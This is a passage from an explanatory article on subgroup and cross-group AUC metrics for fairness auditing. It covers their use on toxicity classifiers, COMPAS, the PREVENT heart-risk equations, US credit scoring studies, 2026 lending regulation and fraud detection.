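| BPSN AUC | AUC(r, g) | 0.594 | 0.858 |
| BNSP AUC | AUC(g, r) | 0.858 | 0.594 |
| Balanced xAUC, group's positives | AUC(g, all) | 0.828 | 0.828 |
| Balanced xAUC, group's negatives | AUC(all, g) | 0.565 | 0.853 |
| gAUC | All pairs involving g | 0.790 | 0.837 |

The thin-file gAUC of 0.790 looks only mildly worrying, even though the scores are useless within that group. This is because more than three quarters of its pairs match a thin-file defaulter with a thick-file repayer, and the model mostly ranks those pairs correctly.

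### Comparing positives with positives

All the metrics so far count pairs of a positive and a negative, where one order is right and the other wrong. Borkan and colleagues add a metric for pairs with the same outcome, where neither order is right. If group membership makes no difference to scores, a positive from the subgroup should outscore a positive from the background half the time. The Average Equality Gap, or AEG, measures the departure from a half:

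Positive AEG = ½ − P(a background positive outscores a subgroup positive)

The negative AEG does the same for negatives. Both range from −0.5 to 0.5, and a value above zero means the subgroup's scores are higher. (The paper also defines the AEG as an area between true positive rates, which has the opposite sign, but its results follow the version here.) For thin-file borrowers, the positive AEG is −0.09, so defaulters score slightly lower than thick-file defaulters. The negative AEG is +0.36, so thin-file repayers score much higher than thick-file repayers.

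The AEG can detect a shift that leaves every AUC almost perfect. In one of Borkan and colleagues' simulations, a subgroup scores a little higher than the background, but its negatives score below nearly all the background's positives. The three AUCs are 0.99 or 1, while both AEGs are 0.42. Whether this shift is a failure depends on how the scores are used. A single threshold still separates the outcomes almost perfectly, so a moderator who only deletes comments above it would not notice the shift. An insurer that set prices by the score would overcharge the subgroup.

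The size of an AEG is a poor guide to the size of the shift, though. If every background positive scored 0.90 and every subgroup positive 0.91, the positive AEG would be at its maximum of 0.5. An AEG can also be zero when the scores differ in some other way. In another simulation, the subgroup's scores are more spread out than the background's but have the same averages, and the positives and negatives don't overlap. All three AUCs are 1 and both AEGs are within 0.02 of zero, so none of the five metrics reveals the difference.

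### Toxic comments: a shift that subgroup AUCs missed

Borkan and colleagues built these metrics to examine the Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores online comments for toxicity. A positive is a toxic comment. They compared the first version of the model, TOXICITY@1, with TOXICITY@6, which had additional training data to reduce bias around identity terms.

The first test used 77,000 simple sentences generated from templates, with 50 identity terms and equal numbers of toxic and harmless examples. The results for three terms were:

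| Term | Model | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Negative AEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | TOXICITY@1 | 0.98 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| homosexual | TOXICITY@6 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| gay | TOXICITY@1 | 0.98 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| gay | TOXICITY@6 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| lesbian | TOXICITY@1 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| lesbian | TOXICITY@6 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.41 |

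The first model's scores separated toxic sentences containing "homosexual" from harmless ones almost perfectly, so it would have passed a check of subgroup AUCs alone. But a harmless sentence with that word scored higher than a toxic sentence without it more than half the time. As a result, no single threshold could have caught most of the toxic sentences without also flagging harmless ones that contained the word.

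The later model made far fewer of these errors, but the negative AEGs barely changed. Harmless sentences containing the three words still scored higher than other harmless sentences nearly every time. The developers had reduced the shift enough that most of these sentences scored below the toxic ones, but had not eliminated it.

Template sentences are much easier to classify than real comments, so Borkan and colleagues also collected about 1.8 million comments from online forums. Crowd workers rated all of them for toxicity and labelled the identities mentioned in 450,000. Overall, 8% of comments were toxic, compared with 28% of the 10,997 that mentioned homosexuality and 14% of the 53,429 that mentioned women. If a metric mixes groups, readers could mistake these differences for the model's errors, which is one reason to fix which group each comment in a pair comes from.

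The real comments produced lower AUCs and more variation between groups. Subgroup and BPSN AUCs were generally lower than BNSP AUCs, so the usual error was again to score harmless comments about identity too high. This error was worst for groups that are often attacked online, such as Black, Jewish and gay people. Among comments shorter than 100 characters, TOXICITY@6 did better than TOXICITY@1 for most groups, as its developers intended. Among all comments, AUCs changed much less between the two versions. The results depend on the crowd workers' ratings, and Borkan and colleagues acknowledge that they make a significant assumption in treating these labels as reliable.

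Bikkanur and Zorian (2019), in *Debiasing Personal Identities in Toxicity Classification*, used the same comments to train two versions of the language model BERT on 360,975 comments each. One training set was a mixture, and the other left out comments that referred strongly to any identity. The overall AUCs were 0.970 for the mixed model and 0.973 for the filtered one, which suggests that the choice hardly matters. The results for comments about homosexuality were quite different:

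| Model | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed training data | 0.861 | 0.870 | 0.973 |
| Identity comments removed | 0.817 | 0.944 | 0.927 |

The filtered model generally gave these comments lower scores, which protected harmless comments but made toxic ones harder to catch. It also ranked comments within the group less accurately. Most other groups had a similar pattern. A platform that deletes comments automatically might prefer the filtered model, while one that sends high-scoring comments to human moderators might not. The overall AUC doesn't help them choose.

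### COMPAS: equal accuracy within groups

The dispute over COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, was partly about which pairs to count. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool's error rates differed between Black and white defendants. The developer, then called Northpointe, replied that the AUCs within the two groups were similar and called this "accuracy equity".

Kallus and Zhou's COMPAS model is relevant to that reply. They fitted a logistic regression to the records of 6,167 defendants instead of testing the commercial scores, and repeated the train-test split 50 times. They counted defendants who did not reoffend within two years as positives, so a higher score means a lower predicted risk, the reverse of the usual convention.

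The within-group AUC is slightly higher for Black defendants (0.737) than for white defendants (0.701). The cross-group AUC is 0.604 for Black non-reoffenders and 0.813 for white non-reoffenders. This gap of 0.21 is large compared with the standard errors of the two cross-group AUCs, which are about 0.02.

The reversed labels make these numbers easy to misread when compared with Borkan and colleagues' metrics. If reoffending is the positive outcome and high scores mean high risk, 0.604 is the BPSN AUC for Black defendants, which concerns those who did not reoffend but whom the model treats as risky. Reversing both the labels and the scores leaves all four figures unchanged but swaps the names BPSN and BNSP.

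The balanced versions help locate the problem. When Kallus and Zhou compared each group's non-reoffenders with all reoffenders, the AUC was 0.698 for Black defendants and 0.781 for white defendants. When they compared each group's reoffenders with all non-reoffenders, it was 0.766 for Black defendants and 0.641 for white defendants. The second gap is larger, so they conclude that much of the disparity comes from white reoffenders receiving risk scores that are too low. In one test split, 15 white reoffenders ranked as safer than nearly all the Black defendants who didn't reoffend.

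A second algorithm, which optimises ranking directly, produced almost the same cross-group AUCs, 0.599 and 0.827. Kallus and Zhou take this as a sign that the disparity doesn't depend on the type of model. Two models trained on the same records are weak evidence for that, but they suggest that the gap comes from the data rather than from logistic regression.

### PREVENT: two group-level metrics that disagree

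The American Heart Association's PREVENT equations estimate a person's risk of cardiovascular disease. Because patients leave a study at different times, researchers often test such models with the concordance index instead of the AUC. Among pairs in which one person is known to have had the event first, the index is the share in which that person had the higher score. Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues split the index by group, as Kallus and Zhou split the AUC.

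In about 20,000 patients from Truveta, a database of US medical records, the PREVENT equations had a within-group concordance of 0.825 for women and 0.745 for men, so they seemed to work better for women. In pairs of one man and one woman, they ranked the two correctly 81.5% of the time when the man had the event first, and 75.5% when the woman did. If a clinic used the scores to decide whom to treat first, high-risk women would more often end up behind lower-risk men, despite the better ranking among women.

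Wang, Hong and colleagues, some of whom were also on the first team, later applied their group-level metrics to a larger sample from the same database. The test set had 166,088 people, of whom 2,934 (1.8%) developed atherosclerotic disease such as a heart attack or stroke. They calculated the gAUC by treating the event as a yes-or-no outcome, and a group-level concordance index (gCI) by using the event's timing.

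| Group | Within-group concordance | gCI | Within-group AUC | gAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic or Latino | 0.779 | 0.841 | 0.781 | 0.710 |
| Not Hispanic or Latino | 0.789 | 0.775 | 0.777 | 0.785 |
| Asian | 0.769 | 0.840 | 0.785 | 0.710 |
| Black | 0.777 | 0.765 | 0.772 | 0.790 |
| White | 0.776 | 0.767 | 0.773 | 0.789 |
| Public insurance | 0.683 | 0.630 | 0.676 | 0.825 |

The within-group figures hardly differ by ethnicity or race, while the group-level figures do. Wang, Hong and colleagues conclude that the group-level metrics reveal disparities that a within-group check would miss. But the two group-level metrics contradict each other: PREVENT is worse for Hispanic patients than for others by gAUC, but better by gCI. For people on public insurance, the gCI is poor (0.630) and the gAUC is good (0.825). In all six rows, one of the two metrics is above the within-group figures and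 the other is below them.

The two analyses should give similar results. Since only 1.8% of people had an event, almost every pair in either analysis matches someone who had one with someone who didn't. The analyses differ mainly in how they treat people whose records end early. The within-group columns agree to within 0.016, but the group-level columns differ by as much as 0.195. The article describes the binary results as "related but not identical" and doesn't explain the reversal.

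Each metric seems to include only one kind of cross-group pair, either the group's positives with other people's negatives or the reverse. If people on public insurance tend to have higher scores, perhaps because many are older, their positives are easy to rank above other people's negatives, but other people's positives are hard to rank above their negatives. Counting only the easy pairs would produce a high figure like 0.825, and counting only the hard ones a low figure like 0.630. The pattern would be reversed for Hispanic and Asian patients if their scores tend to be lower. This would account for every row, but it is a guess from the published figures. An extreme difference between groups in length of follow-up could also make the metrics differ.

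Until someone resolves the contradiction, the values 0.710 and 0.785 are poor evidence that PREVENT works less well for Hispanic patients. They suggest, though, that groups with nearly equal within-group AUCs can differ considerably in how their scores compare with everyone else's.

### Can a cross-group gap reflect real risk?

Even a perfectly calibrated score can produce a large cross-group gap when the groups differ in risk. Suppose a lender knows every borrower's true chance of default, which is either 20% or 80%, and uses it as the score. In group A, 80 borrowers have a 20% chance of default and 20 have an 80% chance. In group B, the counts are reversed.

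| | Defaulters scored 20% | Defaulters scored 80% | Repayers scored 20% | Repayers scored 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 16 | 16 | 64 | 4 |
| Group B | 4 | 64 | 16 | 16 |

Every score is exactly right, and the within-group AUC is 0.72 in both groups. Even so, counting ties as half, a defaulter from B outscores a repayer from A 94% of the time, while a defaulter from A outscores a repayer from B only 50% of the time.

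The lender could remove the gap only by making the scores worse. Even if it broke every tie by ranking the borrower from A as riskier, the two figures would be 0.89 and 0.75. To close the remaining gap, it would have to rank some borrowers from A with a 20% chance of default as riskier than borrowers from B with an 80% chance.

Kallus and Zhou acknowledge that treating a disparity as wrong when base rates differ assumes that innocent people should face similar risks of being misranked, whatever their group's rate of offending. They also rescaled the scores of Black defendants in the COMPAS data, which made the cross-group AUCs nearly equal, at 0.724 and 0.716. This lowered the pooled AUC only slightly, from 0.743 to 0.730. But the original scores were well calibrated, so the rescaled probabilities would be wrong for the defendants whose scores changed.

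The same doubt applies to a mortality study by Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, which used records of 7,874 Minnesota residents aged 50 or over. A standard survival model ranked mixed pairs correctly 80% of the time when the man died first and only 43% when the woman did. Removing sex from the model changed these figures to 64% and 63%, and barely changed the concordance within each sex. But if men really do die sooner than women with the same test results, the new model understates men's risk and overstates women's. The study reports no calibration check that would settle this.

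Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues nonetheless defend judging a model by cross-group pairs. Drawing on the philosopher John Rawls, they argue that people with similar medical needs should have similar chances of being prioritised, whatever their group. They add that calibration isn't enough, but they go too far in saying that a perfectly calibrated model could have the order totally wrong. If higher scores go with higher observed rates, as calibration requires, the pooled AUC can't be below 0.5. Their moral argument doesn't depend on that claim, because a woman who needs treatment and loses her place to a man who doesn't is worse off even if the score was the best available estimate.

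A cross-group gap is evidence about which group bears the errors, but it doesn't by itself show that the model is at fault. The most useful check is to compare observed outcome rates among people from different groups who have the same score. If the rates match, the gap comes from real differences in recorded risk or from differences in how informative the available data are about each group. If the rates differ, the model is scoring one group too high or too low. This assumes that the recorded outcomes are accurate for both groups.

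### Matching the pairs to the decision

A subgroup should be judged on within-group pairs when its members compete only with each other. For example, a lender might have a fixed budget for loans to thin-file applicants, or a bank might have a separate team for fraud against business customers. In both cases, how the group's scores compare with everyone else's doesn't affect who gets a loan or whose payments the team checks.

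Cross-group pairs matter when everyone shares a threshold or a queue. Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues give waiting lists, referral queues and rationed treatments as examples. They consider cross-group order less important for a cheap preventive service that every eligible person can have, where calibration and error rates at the threshold may be more useful to a clinic. Within-group pairs still count in a shared queue, because members of the same group are in it too.

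The choice between the two cross-group directions depends on who would be harmed. If a bank is mainly worried about blocking older customers' honest payments, it should look at the BPSN AUC for older customers. If it is more worried about missing frauds against them, it should look at the BNSP AUC. A high score can also benefit the person who gets it, as when a hospital offers extra care to high-risk patients. In that case, a low BNSP AUC can mean that sick people in the subgroup are going without help.

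The thin-file lender needs both the within-group AUC and the BPSN AUC. The BPSN AUC of 0.594 means a single cut-off for all applicants will turn away many thin-file borrowers who would have repaid. A separate, more lenient cut-off for thin files would admit more of them. But the within-group AUC of 0.5 means the score ranks thin-file applicants no better than chance, so the separate cut-off would admit defaulters at the same rate as repayers.

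## What have subgroup measurements found in credit scoring?

Two large studies of US consumers measured AUC by subgroup, and both found that standard credit scores rank minority and low-income borrowers less accurately than other borrowers. The studies reach different conclusions about how much of the gap a better model can close.

### Credit scores among mortgage applicants

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, tested VantageScore 3.0, a widely used US credit score. They linked records from the credit bureau TransUnion, covering 50 million people from 2009 to 2017, with property deeds and a marketing database of names and addresses. Their low-income group is the bottom quarter of applicants by estimated income. They used names and addresses to infer who belonged to a racial or ethnic minority, which misclassifies some people.

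Rejected applicants are the main difficulty in a study like this, because nobody knows whether they would have repaid the mortgage. Leaving them out would test the score only on people whom lenders had already judged safe. Blattner and Nelson instead looked at whether applicants repaid their other debts. They counted applicants as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity line of credit in the 24 months after applying. About 91% of the rejected applicants had some credit product, so this information exists for most of them.

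They checked the substitute on approved applicants, whose mortgage payments they could see. Among people who defaulted on another debt, 42% also fell behind on the mortgage, compared with 4% of everyone else. But 65% of the people who fell behind on the mortgage had not defaulted on another debt. The AUCs below therefore measure how well the score predicts default on other debts, which is related to mortgage default but far from identical to it.

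Blattner and Nelson also had to infer the rejections. They assumed an applicant was rejected if a mortgage lender checked the person's credit and no new mortgage followed within three quarters, so people who changed their minds were also counted as rejected.

| Applicants | AUC | Gini |
|---|---|---|
| Non-minority | 0.863 | 0.726 |
| Minority | 0.805 | 0.610 |
| Higher income | 0.868 | 0.736 |
| Low income | 0.787 | 0.574 |

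The AUC is 7% lower for minority applicants and 9% lower for low-income applicants. These percentages understate the gaps because an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The Gini, which is zero at chance, is 16% lower for minority applicants and 22% lower for low-income applicants. The score misranks 19.5% of minority pairs, compared with 13.7% of non-minority pairs.

A second method gave similar results. US regulators periodically examine whether banks lend enough in poorer areas, and banks lend more freely shortly before an exam. The extra loans show how often borrowers who only just qualify default. If a lender's information were worthless, these borrowers would default no more often than its average borrower, so the difference between the two default rates indicates how much the lender knows. From this and other evidence, Blattner and Nelson estimated that the standard deviation of the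 random error in the score is 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. Their estimates imply an AUC 5% lower for minority applicants and 10% lower for low-income ones.

They then simulated a mortgage market in which the score was equally precise for everybody. The approval rate for minority applicants rose from 37.4% to 45.4%, which closed about half the gap with other applicants. For low-income applicants it rose only from 35.7% to 36.5%, which closed less than a twentieth of the gap. The paper's abstract describes a reduction of about half for disadvantaged groups in general, but for approval rates this is true only of minority applicants.

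### Is the model or the data at fault?

Blattner and Nelson distinguish two reasons why a score might work less well for some groups. One is modelling bias, where the model makes poor use of the information it has about a group, which a better statistical method can fix. The other is data bias, where the records contain less information about who in the group will default, so a better method cannot fix the problem.

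Modelling bias can arise in two ways. First, default may depend on different factors in different groups, while a single model fits one pattern to everyone. US law forbids lenders from using race in a credit model, so the model can't adjust for race directly. Second, a model may fit the majority best because most of its training examples come from that group.

To test for both, Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on data from 364,979 mortgage applicants, using up to 219 variables from credit reports. In one test they trained a separate model for each group. In another they trained a single model on data weighted so that both groups counted equally. The table shows the AUCs for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees.

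| Model | Non-minority | Minority | Gap | Higher income | Low income | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VantageScore 3.0 | 0.829 | 0.774 | 0.055 | 0.830 | 0.744 | 0.086 |
| XGBoost, one model | 0.887 | 0.840 | 0.047 | 0.891 | 0.814 | 0.077 |
| XGBoost, separate models | 0.887 | 0.839 | 0.048 | 0.888 | 0.814 | 0.074 |
| XGBoost, reweighted data | 0.886 | 0.840 | 0.046 | 0.888 | 0.812 | 0.076 |

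Neither change made much difference. It seems unlikely that separate training helped minority applicants but the smaller training set cancelled the benefit, because when Blattner and Nelson cut the non-minority training set to the same size, the model's AUC fell only from 0.887 to 0.884. The separate models also relied on much the same variables, which suggests that similar factors predict default in both groups.

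AUC varied more with the contents of the credit file. VantageScore's AUC was 0.72 for applicants with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14. Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants' files into nine types. They called a file thin if it had fewer than nine accounts or less than ten years of history, and clean if it showed no past default. They called a default severe if it was 90 days or more.

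| Type of file | AUC, non-minority | AUC, minority | Share of non-minority | Share of minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin, clean | 0.827 | 0.752 | 15.1% | 14.3% |
| Thin, mild default | 0.752 | 0.726 | 3.7% | 4.5% |
| Thin, severe default | 0.688 | 0.665 | 10.9% | 23.8% |
| Thick without mortgage, clean | 0.837 | 0.788 | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Thick without mortgage, mild default | 0.744 | 0.715 | 4.1% | 3.5% |
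| Thick without mortgage, severe default | 0.709 | 0.705 | 10.8% | 16.9% |
| Thick with mortgage, clean | 0.820 | 0.792 | 25.3% | 11.1% |
| Thick with mortgage, mild default | 0.764 | 0.727 | 9.7% | 6.3% |
| Thick with mortgage, severe default | 0.756 | 0.738 | 9.8% | 12.4% |

They then averaged the nine AUCs for each group, weighting each type of file by how common it is in that group. The average is 0.779 for non-minority applicants and 0.725 for minority applicants. They attribute 0.025 of the 0.054 gap, or 46%, to minority applicants more often having the types of file on which the score does badly. The corresponding share for low-income applicants is 53%.

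The paper's usual example of poor data is the thin file, but past defaults seem to matter more for minority applicants. Differences in the mix of files account for about 0.020 of the gap when the files in the table are grouped only by default history, and about 0.007 when they are grouped only by thickness and mortgage. More than half of minority applicants had a severe default on file, compared with about a third of the others.

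The estimate that file composition explains about half of the gap is rough. Averaging the AUCs within nine types of file leaves out every pair in which the defaulter and repayer have different types of file, which is most pairs. This is why both averages are about 0.05 below the AUCs for VantageScore in the previous table. Blattner and Nelson acknowledge that their calculation is a linear approximation.

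The rest of the gap is largest among clean files. It is 0.075 for thin, clean files and almost zero for thick files with a severe default and no mortgage. So the score is especially poor at predicting a minority applicant's first default. One possible reason is that minority applicants borrow more from payday lenders and others who don't report to the main bureaus, but adding payday-loan records to the models didn't reduce the gap. Another is that less stable incomes make first defaults harder to predict, though Blattner and Nelson's evidence for this is only suggestive.

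### A better model for all consumers

In *Credit Scores*, Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) studied a sample of all US consumers with a credit record, whether or not they had applied for a loan. The data come from a panel of one million households from the credit bureau Experian, and the results cover 2006 to mid-2016. They compared an unnamed, widely used credit score with their own model, which averages the predictions of a neural network and a set of decision trees. The model uses 79 variables from credit reports and excludes age, income and location, as the law requires. For each quarter, they trained it on data from two years earlier.

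A positive is a consumer who is at least 90 days late on any debt at some point in the next eight quarters. The AUC averaged 0.856 for the credit score and 0.906 for the model. The improvement was larger for disadvantaged groups, especially for members with thin files.

| Group | Thin-file share | Score, all | Model, all | Score, thin | Model, thin | Score, thick | Model, thick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
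| Minority | 64% | 0.802 | 0.881 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Non-minority | 47% | 0.864 | 0.910 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Lowest-income fifth | 93% | 0.735 | 0.855 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Higher income | 39% | 0.867 | 0.908 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Under 30 | 89% | 0.824 | 0.881 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 30 and over | 39% | 0.865 | 0.913 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

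Here a thin file has less than ten years of history or fewer than three types of credit product. The columns for low-income and young consumers seem to be swapped in the paper's breakdown by file type, so the table above switches them back. As printed, the score's AUC among low-income consumers is 0.82 for thin files and 0.89 for thick ones. Those figures could hardly produce the group's overall AUC of 0.735 when 93% of the group has thin files. After the switch, the figures fit the groups' overall AUCs and a separate calculation in the paper of how much file composition matters.

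The better ranking among low-income consumers barely changes the pooled AUC. The lowest-income fifth has a default rate of 37%, compared with 14% for everyone else, so pairs within the group make up about 6% of all pairs. Raising the group's AUC from 0.735 to 0.855 adds only about 0.007 to the pooled AUC through those pairs.

Neither study reports cross-group AUCs, but Albanesi and Vamossy compare each consumer's place in the overall ranking under the standard score and under the model. Low-income consumers who didn't default ranked about six percentiles higher, or safer, under the model. This suggests that the standard score overstates the risk of many reliable low-income borrowers relative to other people, as well as ranking low-income borrowers poorly against each other.

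Such errors can affect who gets credit. Among consumers with Subprime credit scores, those the model would have moved up to Near Prime had a default rate of 17%, compared with 48% for those it would have left in Subprime. After adjusting for age, 38% of Subprime consumers had a credit card, compared with 67% of Near Prime consumers.

### Why the two studies disagree

Blattner and Nelson's figures show that machine learning gives minority applicants a large benefit. XGBoost raised their AUC from 0.774 to 0.840, which is higher than VantageScore's AUC for non-minority applicants. It raised the non-minority AUC by nearly as much, so most of the gap remained. Albanesi and Vamossy find that machine learning helps disadvantaged borrowers even when their data are poor. They present this as contrary to Blattner and Nelson's results, but both studies show a benefit.

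The disagreement is therefore about the gap between groups:

| Study and group | Gap with credit score | Gap with machine learning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blattner and Nelson, minority | 0.055 | 0.047 | 15% |
| Blattner and Nelson, low income | 0.086 | 0.077 | 10% |
| Albanesi and Vamossy, minority | 0.062 | 0.029 | 53% |
| Albanesi and Vamossy, low income | 0.132 | 0.053 | 60% |

Part of the explanation may be that Albanesi and Vamossy's population includes many people who are already in default. In a typical quarter, 7.8% of consumers were at least 90 days late on a debt, while 18.4% were that late at some point in the following eight quarters. Anyone already in default who stays there for another quarter counts as a positive, so these people could make up as much as two fifths of all positives. A model given the current state of each account can identify them easily. Such people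 are probably much rarer among mortgage applicants.

The pattern of improvement fits this explanation. Among minority consumers with a delinquent account, the AUC rose from 0.63 with the score to 0.85 with the model. Among those who were up to date on every account, it rose only from 0.74 to 0.81. Even so, the AUC gap between minority and other consumers who were up to date fell from 0.07 to 0.04, a bigger reduction than Blattner and Nelson found, so existing defaults are probably only part of the explanation.

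The studies also define minorities differently. Albanesi and Vamossy counted everyone in a ZIP code as a minority consumer if more than half of its residents were Black or Hispanic. This misclassifies many people, which could blur differences between groups. They also matched some consumers to mortgage records that state the borrower's race. When the model replaced the score, minority borrowers in this matched sample fell about one percentile relative to other borrowers, whereas minority consumers in the full sample rose about one. This comparison uses rank rather than AUC, but it is a reason to doubt that the full-sample results apply to people with mortgages.

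To settle the question, researchers would need to run both kinds of model on the same people, with the same definition of default and group labels, and leave out anyone already in default. If the gap among mortgage applicants then fell by half, the remaining disagreement would be about how good Blattner and Nelson's models were. If it fell by only a tenth, lenders would need better data. Adding new information, such as rent payment records, would help show whether the remaining gap comes from missing data or from defaults that nobody could have predicted. Albanesi and Vamossy agree that more informative data could raise the AUCs for these groups further.

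Both studies provide little evidence about people outside the credit system. Albanesi and Vamossy cite an official estimate that 11% of US consumers have no credit score, and that these people are disproportionately young, poor or from minority groups. The data are also about a decade old, and credit bureaus have updated their scores since then.

### Smaller and more recent studies

Sudjianto and Liu looked for groups on which models performed poorly, without naming the groups in advance. They used a public dataset of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, from 2009 or earlier. They trained three models, each made of very simple decision trees, to predict who would default the following month, and tested them on a fifth of the clients. The pooled AUCs were between 0.774 and 0.780. When they divided the clients into clusters, many clusters had fairly high AUCs, but a few had AUCs near or below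 0.6.

This shows that a model with a respectable pooled AUC can still rank clients poorly within some clusters of real lending data, but it shows little more. MoDeVa.ai, a commercial tool for testing models, generated the clusters. A lender would need to know who is in the weak clusters and how many defaulters each contains before acting on them. Some of the low AUCs may be due to chance, since only 6,000 test clients were split among the clusters. People in the same cluster also tend to be similar, which makes them harder to rank than a more varied population.

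In *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, Atif and Giudici (2026) compared the sizes of prediction errors across groups of US mortgage applicants. They tested a logistic regression, two tree-based models and a neural network, and rejected the hypothesis that errors were distributed equally for all four. They conclude that the disparity comes from the lending data rather than from any one algorithm, a view Blattner and Nelson broadly share.

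The mortgage data record lenders' decisions rather than repayment, so they can't be used to measure how well a model ranks defaulters. Unequal errors between groups also don't necessarily mean the model is bad. If everyone in one group has a 10% chance of refusal and everyone in another has a 30% chance, a model that predicts exactly those probabilities will have average errors of 0.18 and 0.42.

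A subgroup problem can also be limited to certain loans, so a check of only the full sample can miss it. Atif and Giudici describe a 2025 study by Babaei and colleagues, again of US mortgage applications, in which race seemed to have little influence on predictions overall but a strong influence for large loans.

Atif and Giudici cite a 2021 study by Bono and colleagues that compared traditional scorecards with machine learning on a large UK credit dataset. Machine learning made predictions more accurate without systematically making them less fair to protected groups, but this doesn't mean that it closed any existing gaps between groups.

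### What the law and supervisors ask of lenders

US bank supervisors encourage lenders to test their models but don't require AUCs by subgroup. In April 2026 the three federal banking agencies issued new guidance on model risk, the risk of losses or other harm from models that are wrong or that banks misuse. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced guidance from 2011. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

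Under the new guidance, validation includes checking that a model's design is sound and comparing its predictions with actual outcomes. A bank could make that comparison separately for thin-file borrowers, but it doesn't have to. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that the guidance isn't enforceable and that supervisors won't criticise a bank for departing from it. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers statistical credit scores but excludes generative AI and AI agents.

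Fair-lending law has also become less demanding. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race and sex. Regulation B, which implements the Act, used to include an "effects test", under which a practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group could be unlawful even if the lender didn't intend the harm. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test in April 2026. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* page states that the Act doesn't recognise effects-test liability.

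Bloomberg Government reported in *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) that, under a new rule, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) will no longer use statistical analyses of disparate impact to enforce the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) that the rule would take effect on July 21, 2026, and warned that courts might not accept the bureau's reading of the Act. The rule interprets only ECOA, so lenders may still face claims under other federal or state laws.

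The effects test concerned outcomes such as refusals, not ranking accuracy. A lender whose score ranked minority applicants at random might have passed it, as long as the lender approved them at about the same rate as everyone else.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring subgroup measurements. It treats AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for possible biases and document how accurate the system is, both overall and for the specific groups of people it is meant for. The Act doesn't specify AUC or set a minimum accuracy for any group. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties for credit scoring until December 2027.

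## What have they found in fraud scoring?

Researchers who study fraud models rarely publish AUCs by subgroup. They usually pick a threshold and compare how often it flags honest people in each group. This suits how banks use the scores. A fraud team acts only on the highest scores, while an AUC mostly reflects how the model ranks people with lower ones.

### The top of the ranking

Fraud is usually rarer than default. *Turning the Tables* (Jesus, Pombal and colleagues, 2022) describes online account applications at a large bank, where between 0.85% and 1.5% were fraudulent each month. At such low rates, even a strict threshold flags many more honest people than fraudsters. If 100 out of 10,000 applications are fraudulent and the false positive rate is 5%, the bank turns away 495 honest applicants. If it catches 56 of the frauds, it refuses almost nine honest people for each fraudster.

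Both kinds of error do harm. A fraudster who gets an account will quickly use up its credit line or receive illicit payments through it, and the bank bears the loss. An honest applicant who is refused may go to a competitor, and may struggle to get a bank account at all, which EU law treats as a basic right. In the example, the threshold is worthwhile for the bank only if a missed fraud costs it about nine times as much as a wrongful refusal. *Multiple Attribute Fairness* (M Y, Ravindran and colleagues, 2022), an Adobe study of online payments, states that declining a genuine customer costs much more than accepting a fraudster. It gives no figures, but if that were true of the bank, its threshold would be far too low.

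Companies that buy fraud models therefore often set a maximum false positive rate. Jesus and colleagues set it at 5% and judge a model by its true positive rate at that level.

The AUC is a poor guide to the share of frauds a bank catches at a fixed false positive rate. At a rate of 5%, 95% of honest customers score below the threshold, so 95% of the pairs in the AUC compare a fraud with a customer the bank doesn't flag. Many of these pairs are easy to rank. Suppose the model scores 90% of honest card payments below every fraud, but can't tell the other 10% from frauds and scores both at random. The AUC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. Yet at a false positive rate of 5%, the bank flags a random half of the doubtful payments and misses half the frauds.

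A higher AUC also doesn't guarantee a better ranking of the top cases, as in the earlier example of the lender with money for three loans.

Fraudsters also change their tactics to avoid detection, so researchers usually train a model on older data and test it on newer data. AUC can understate how much the model's performance drops over time. In *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026), a model for detecting illicit transactions had an AUC of 0.977 in a validation period and 0.853 in a later test period. Its average precision, which depends more on the highest-ranked transactions, fell from 0.925 to 0.537. Some of that drop may reflect the lower share of illicit transactions in the later data, since average precision tends to fall with the base rate.

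How much a model's performance drops on newer data depends on its type. *A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking* (2026) tested two models on the latest quarter of a set of transactions. XGBoost's AUC fell by only 0.002, while the AUC of an LSTM, a neural network that reads data in sequence, fell by 0.063. Retraining may only partly help. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), retrained fraud detectors did better than one left unchanged, but all of them got worse over four successive periods.

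### Weak clusters in a card-fraud model

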